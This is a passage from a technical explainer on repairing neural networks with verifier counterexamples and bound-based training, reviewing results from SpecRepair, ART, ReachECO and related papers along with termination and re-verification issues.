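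The requirement should refer to inputs and outputs rather than hidden neurons. With the current weights, N11 is on exactly when x1 > x2, but retraining could make a requirement about N11 true just by turning N11 on for different inputs.

### Repairing the small network

Suppose class 1 must win whenever x1 > x2, and retraining may change only the weight w from N12 to N21, which is currently −0.2:

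N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 + w·N12)

At (4, 3), N11 is 1, N12 is 7 and N22 is 0.2. Class 1 wins there if 0.5 + 7w > 0.2, so w = −0.04 is enough to fix this input. With this weight, however, class 2 still wins at (4, 3.1), only 0.1 away, where N21 is 0.166 and N22 is 0.26.

More generally, when N12 is more than five times N11, class 1 wins only if w > 0.1 − N11/N12. Inputs closer to the line x1 = x2 have a smaller N11/N12, so each new counterexample can raise this limit on w toward 0.1. If each retraining raises w above the current limit by less than the one before, the loop may never end, although w = 0.1 would meet the requirement everywhere.

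Making w too large breaks the old rule that class 1 doesn't win when N11 is off. With w = 0.2, the requirement holds, but class 1 now also wins at (0, 1), where N11 is off and the original network output class 2. Any w above 0.1 breaks the rule, so 0.1 is the only value that meets the requirement and keeps the rule.

### A loop for a household robot

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, add corrected counterexamples to the training data:

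1. Train a network on the data.
2. Ask the verifier for up to 50 inputs that violate the requirement. If there are none, stop.
3. Keep each of these inputs, but replace the network's output with the nearest output that satisfies the requirement.
4. Create 20 variants of each corrected pair by adding random noise, and keep those that satisfy the requirement.
5. Add the new pairs to the data and train a new network from random weights.

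In the paper's example of the third step, a network outputs 10 for the input −3, where the output must not exceed 0. The new training pair is (−3, 0). The label 0 satisfies this constraint but may not be the correct output. It is also the highest output allowed, so a small training error can bring the violation back. The variants in the fourth step are not close to the counterexample, because the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and all values are scaled to between 0 and 1.

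The data set has 11,050 pairs. Each describes a scene with a robot through 28 values and gives human ratings of how appropriate eight actions would be. Zavatteri and colleagues tested two requirements:

- **Child:** if a child is within 0.6 metres, no action may score lower than mopping the floor.
- **Human and animal:** mopping with a human within 0.6 metres may not score higher than mopping in any scene with an animal within 0.6 metres.

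The second requirement compares two inputs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network together. For each requirement, the team ran the loop with three learning rates on five network shapes, which had between 54 and 100 hidden neurons.

| | Child | Human and animal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended in a proof | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Rounds, median (range) | 23 (16–65) | 7 (2–136) |
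| Time, median (range) | 24 minutes (14 minutes–2.5 hours) | 6 minutes (43 seconds–14 hours) |
| Test loss of the first network | 0.059–0.066 | 0.059–0.063 |
| Test loss of the proved network | 0.061–0.067 | 0.066–0.161 |

Training took most of the time in all but one run. In that run, verification took 96 of the 148 minutes.

The perfect success rate may overstate how well the method works. Of the 30 proved networks, 17 have a test loss of 0.066 or 0.067, regardless of their shape. This would happen if each network gave nearly the same scores for every scene, and a network with constant scores automatically meets the second requirement. The paper doesn't report the loss of a constant network, so this is only a suspicion.

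The child requirement also conflicts with the human ratings. About 0.5% of the pairs have a child nearby and satisfy the requirement, while 1.5% violate it, so the ratings contradict it in about three quarters of the scenes where it applies. The loop keeps the violating pairs in the training set.

### Adding counterexamples to the loss

Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, continue training from the existing weights and penalise each counterexample in the loss:

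original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the margin by which the network satisfies the requirement at counterexample i, so it is negative when the network violates the requirement. Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles after each training run that doesn't remove the violation. An optimiser searches for new counterexamples, and the slower verifier runs only when the optimiser finds none.

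With a three-hour limit, this method repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu problems in a median time of just under ten minutes. The repaired networks gave the same advisory as the originals on a median of 99.5% of test inputs. The table lists only 14.5% for one network, but that network's scores changed as little as the others' did, so the figure may be a misprint. A competing method, nRepair, repaired 29 problems, but its median agreement was 87.6%.

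On MNIST, each repair had to guarantee the label of one image when every pixel could change by up to 0.03. All 100 repairs succeeded, but the network's test accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. Repairing ten images at once lowered it to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, 88 of 100 repairs succeeded, but accuracy rose from 58.6% to 69.6%, presumably because the original network benefited from more training.

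### The first version, from 2010

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined retraining with refining a simplified network. Their network had three hidden neurons and predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, this coordinate was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They wanted to prove that the predictions would always stay within this range.

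Pulina and Tacchella's verifier enclosed the smooth activation function in a row of boxes. If it found a genuine counterexample, it stopped and answered "unsafe". If the counterexample was spurious, the tool added the input to the training data, labelled with the network's own output, then trained a new network and made the boxes smaller. They reasoned that a spurious counterexample shows where a slightly less precise network would violate the requirement.

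Without retraining, the tightest provable range was ±0.575 metres. Automatic retraining reduced it to ±0.45, still wider than the target. Labelling the spurious counterexamples with true positions from a simulator reduced it to ±0.40 after one added input and ±0.355 after two.

For comparison, ten networks trained with one correctly labelled random input instead of a counterexample reached ranges between ±0.47 and ±0.60, so the first spurious counterexample was more useful than any of the ten random inputs. The benefit of automatic retraining is less certain, because its range of ±0.45 is only slightly better than the best random result.

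The original network took only 0.64 seconds to train, but decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* points out that repeated retraining would be impractical for networks that take days or weeks to train.

### When the loop is certain to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied a loop that fixes all known counterexamples in each round with the best weights it can find. Whether this loop must end depends on the model, the inputs and the verifier:

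| Model | Inputs the requirement covers | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | bounded region with flat sides | worst violation | yes |
| Single ReLU neuron | box | worst violation, at a corner | yes |
| Neural network | bounded region | worst violation | unknown |
| Neural network | unbounded region | worst violation | no |
| Any of these | any | any violation | no |

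The two positive results also assume a linear requirement. The worst violation then lies at one of the input region's finitely many corners. In a network with hidden layers, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move after each retraining.

The choice of counterexample can determine whether repeated retraining ever repairs a network. For example, suppose a model with one parameter θ outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1. Each retraining picks the θ closest to zero that fixes the known counterexamples, so the repair is complete when θ reaches 1. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, θ takes each of these values in turn and never reaches 1/2. If it returns the worst violation, x = 1, the first retraining completes the repair.

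This weakness seems to matter little in practice. In experiments on ACAS Xu and MNIST, repair was usually faster with a verifier that stopped at the first violation, even though it often took more rounds. Running a quick adversarial attack before the verifier saved more time.

Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, because learning theory guarantees that a finite amount of data is enough. But the guarantee they cite is for learning to make few errors on inputs drawn from some distribution, while a proof requires that there be no violations.

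Most tools therefore set a limit. *SpecRepair* allows a fixed number of repair steps. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) stops after at most 100 rounds, and its training loss jumps whenever new counterexamples are added. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a maximum time and counts a run that reaches it as a failure.

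### Training on a verifier's bounds

Training can also use the bounds that a verifier calculates for a whole region of inputs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *ART* (abstraction refinement-guided training) with a driving system that must report any object in front of the car that is stationary or getting closer. Across all such inputs, simple interval arithmetic puts the score for "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and the score for "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst case these bounds allow, "ignore" leads by 7.625 + 4.25 = 11.875.

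ART uses this worst-case lead, up to a constant factor, as part of the training loss. Once the lead is zero or less for the whole region, the network can never score "ignore" above every other output there, and no separate proof is needed. The bounds are loose at first because they combine scores that can't occur together, so ART keeps halving the regions with the highest loss while it trains. In the example, halving both input ranges once cuts the largest lead from 11.875 to 9.125, and the lead reached zero after 11 training rounds, with 76 regions.

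ART fixed all 36 ACAS Xu networks known to violate a safety property, in about 70 seconds each. On average, the new networks agreed with the originals on 96.1% of test inputs. On a vehicle-collision data set, the network trained with ART provably satisfied 481 of 500 properties, compared with 328 for an existing network, but its accuracy was 96.8% instead of 99.9%.

Lin and colleagues also tried training eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples, but this failed in most cases. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because they saw no further improvement. *SpecRepair* later succeeded on many of the same networks, which suggests that the problem lay partly in their version of the loop.

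Training on bounds has since become an important alternative for neural controllers. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train a controller together with an energy-like function whose decrease at every step proves that the system settles down. They compared their method with counterexample training on a simulated quadrotor. When the controller could observe the full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the region where stability was proved was 16 times as large. With partial observations, the time fell from 8.9 to 0.8 hours, and the region was 164 times as large.

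The reason is that training on individual points can remove every violation and still leave bounds too loose for a quick proof. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues from the same research group, adds that counterexample training typically needs a specially designed starting point.

### Repairs that leave most behaviour unchanged

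Retraining changes weights that affect many inputs at once. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, avoid this by using controllers that divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each. Their method, ReachECO, changes the action in individual cells and leaves all others unchanged. A bad action may cause a crash only several steps later, so the method searches backwards from the violation to find where to intervene.

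They compared it with fine-tuning on a cruise control task, where a car must not hit the vehicle in front. Each method in this table also received the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable:

| Method | Mean time to a proved controller | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 seconds | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning the same kind of controller | 25 seconds | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network | 29 minutes | 47.8% |

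Without that set, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 12.6%. It repaired all five controllers, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. On a docking task, one repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and time steps are finite, though it may return "unknown". The proof doesn't apply to retraining a ReLU network, whose weights can take infinitely many values. The experiments use systems with few dimensions.

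### Earlier proofs after retraining

A proof about an activation pattern applies to one set of weights, so changing the weights requires a new check. In the small network, changing w to 0.2 makes the rule for {N11 off} false. The rule for {N11 on, N12 off} still holds, because w has no effect when N12 is zero.

Pulina and Tacchella reported that adding inputs and retraining can lose a safety range they had proved. Shi and colleagues warn that further training can create violations in regions their method has already verified. Rounding the weights can also invalidate a proof. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, so the final check has to come after the rounding.

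If retraining starts from the existing weights, the old patterns may still hold, so their queries are worth running again. If it starts from random weights, as in the household robot loop, a neuron in the new network is unrelated to the neuron that previously held the same position, so the patterns have to be learned again from new signatures.

Changing only one layer can preserve part of the earlier work. Gopinath and colleagues mention NNrepair, a tool that repairs either an intermediate layer or the last one. If the changed layer comes after the pattern's layer, the same inputs still follow the pattern, so its measured support doesn't change and any proof that a whole region follows it still holds. The claim about the output needs a new proof.

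If the change comes before the pattern's layer, the claim may still hold. The proof that {N21 on} guarantees class 1 uses only the weights after the first layer and the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative, so it holds for any first layer. Changing that layer may, however, change which inputs follow the pattern.

Rechecking can be slow. For the 3,600 ACAS Xu patterns from 2019, it would take another 60 hours after every retraining. It is therefore better to finish repairing the network before extracting and proving its patterns.
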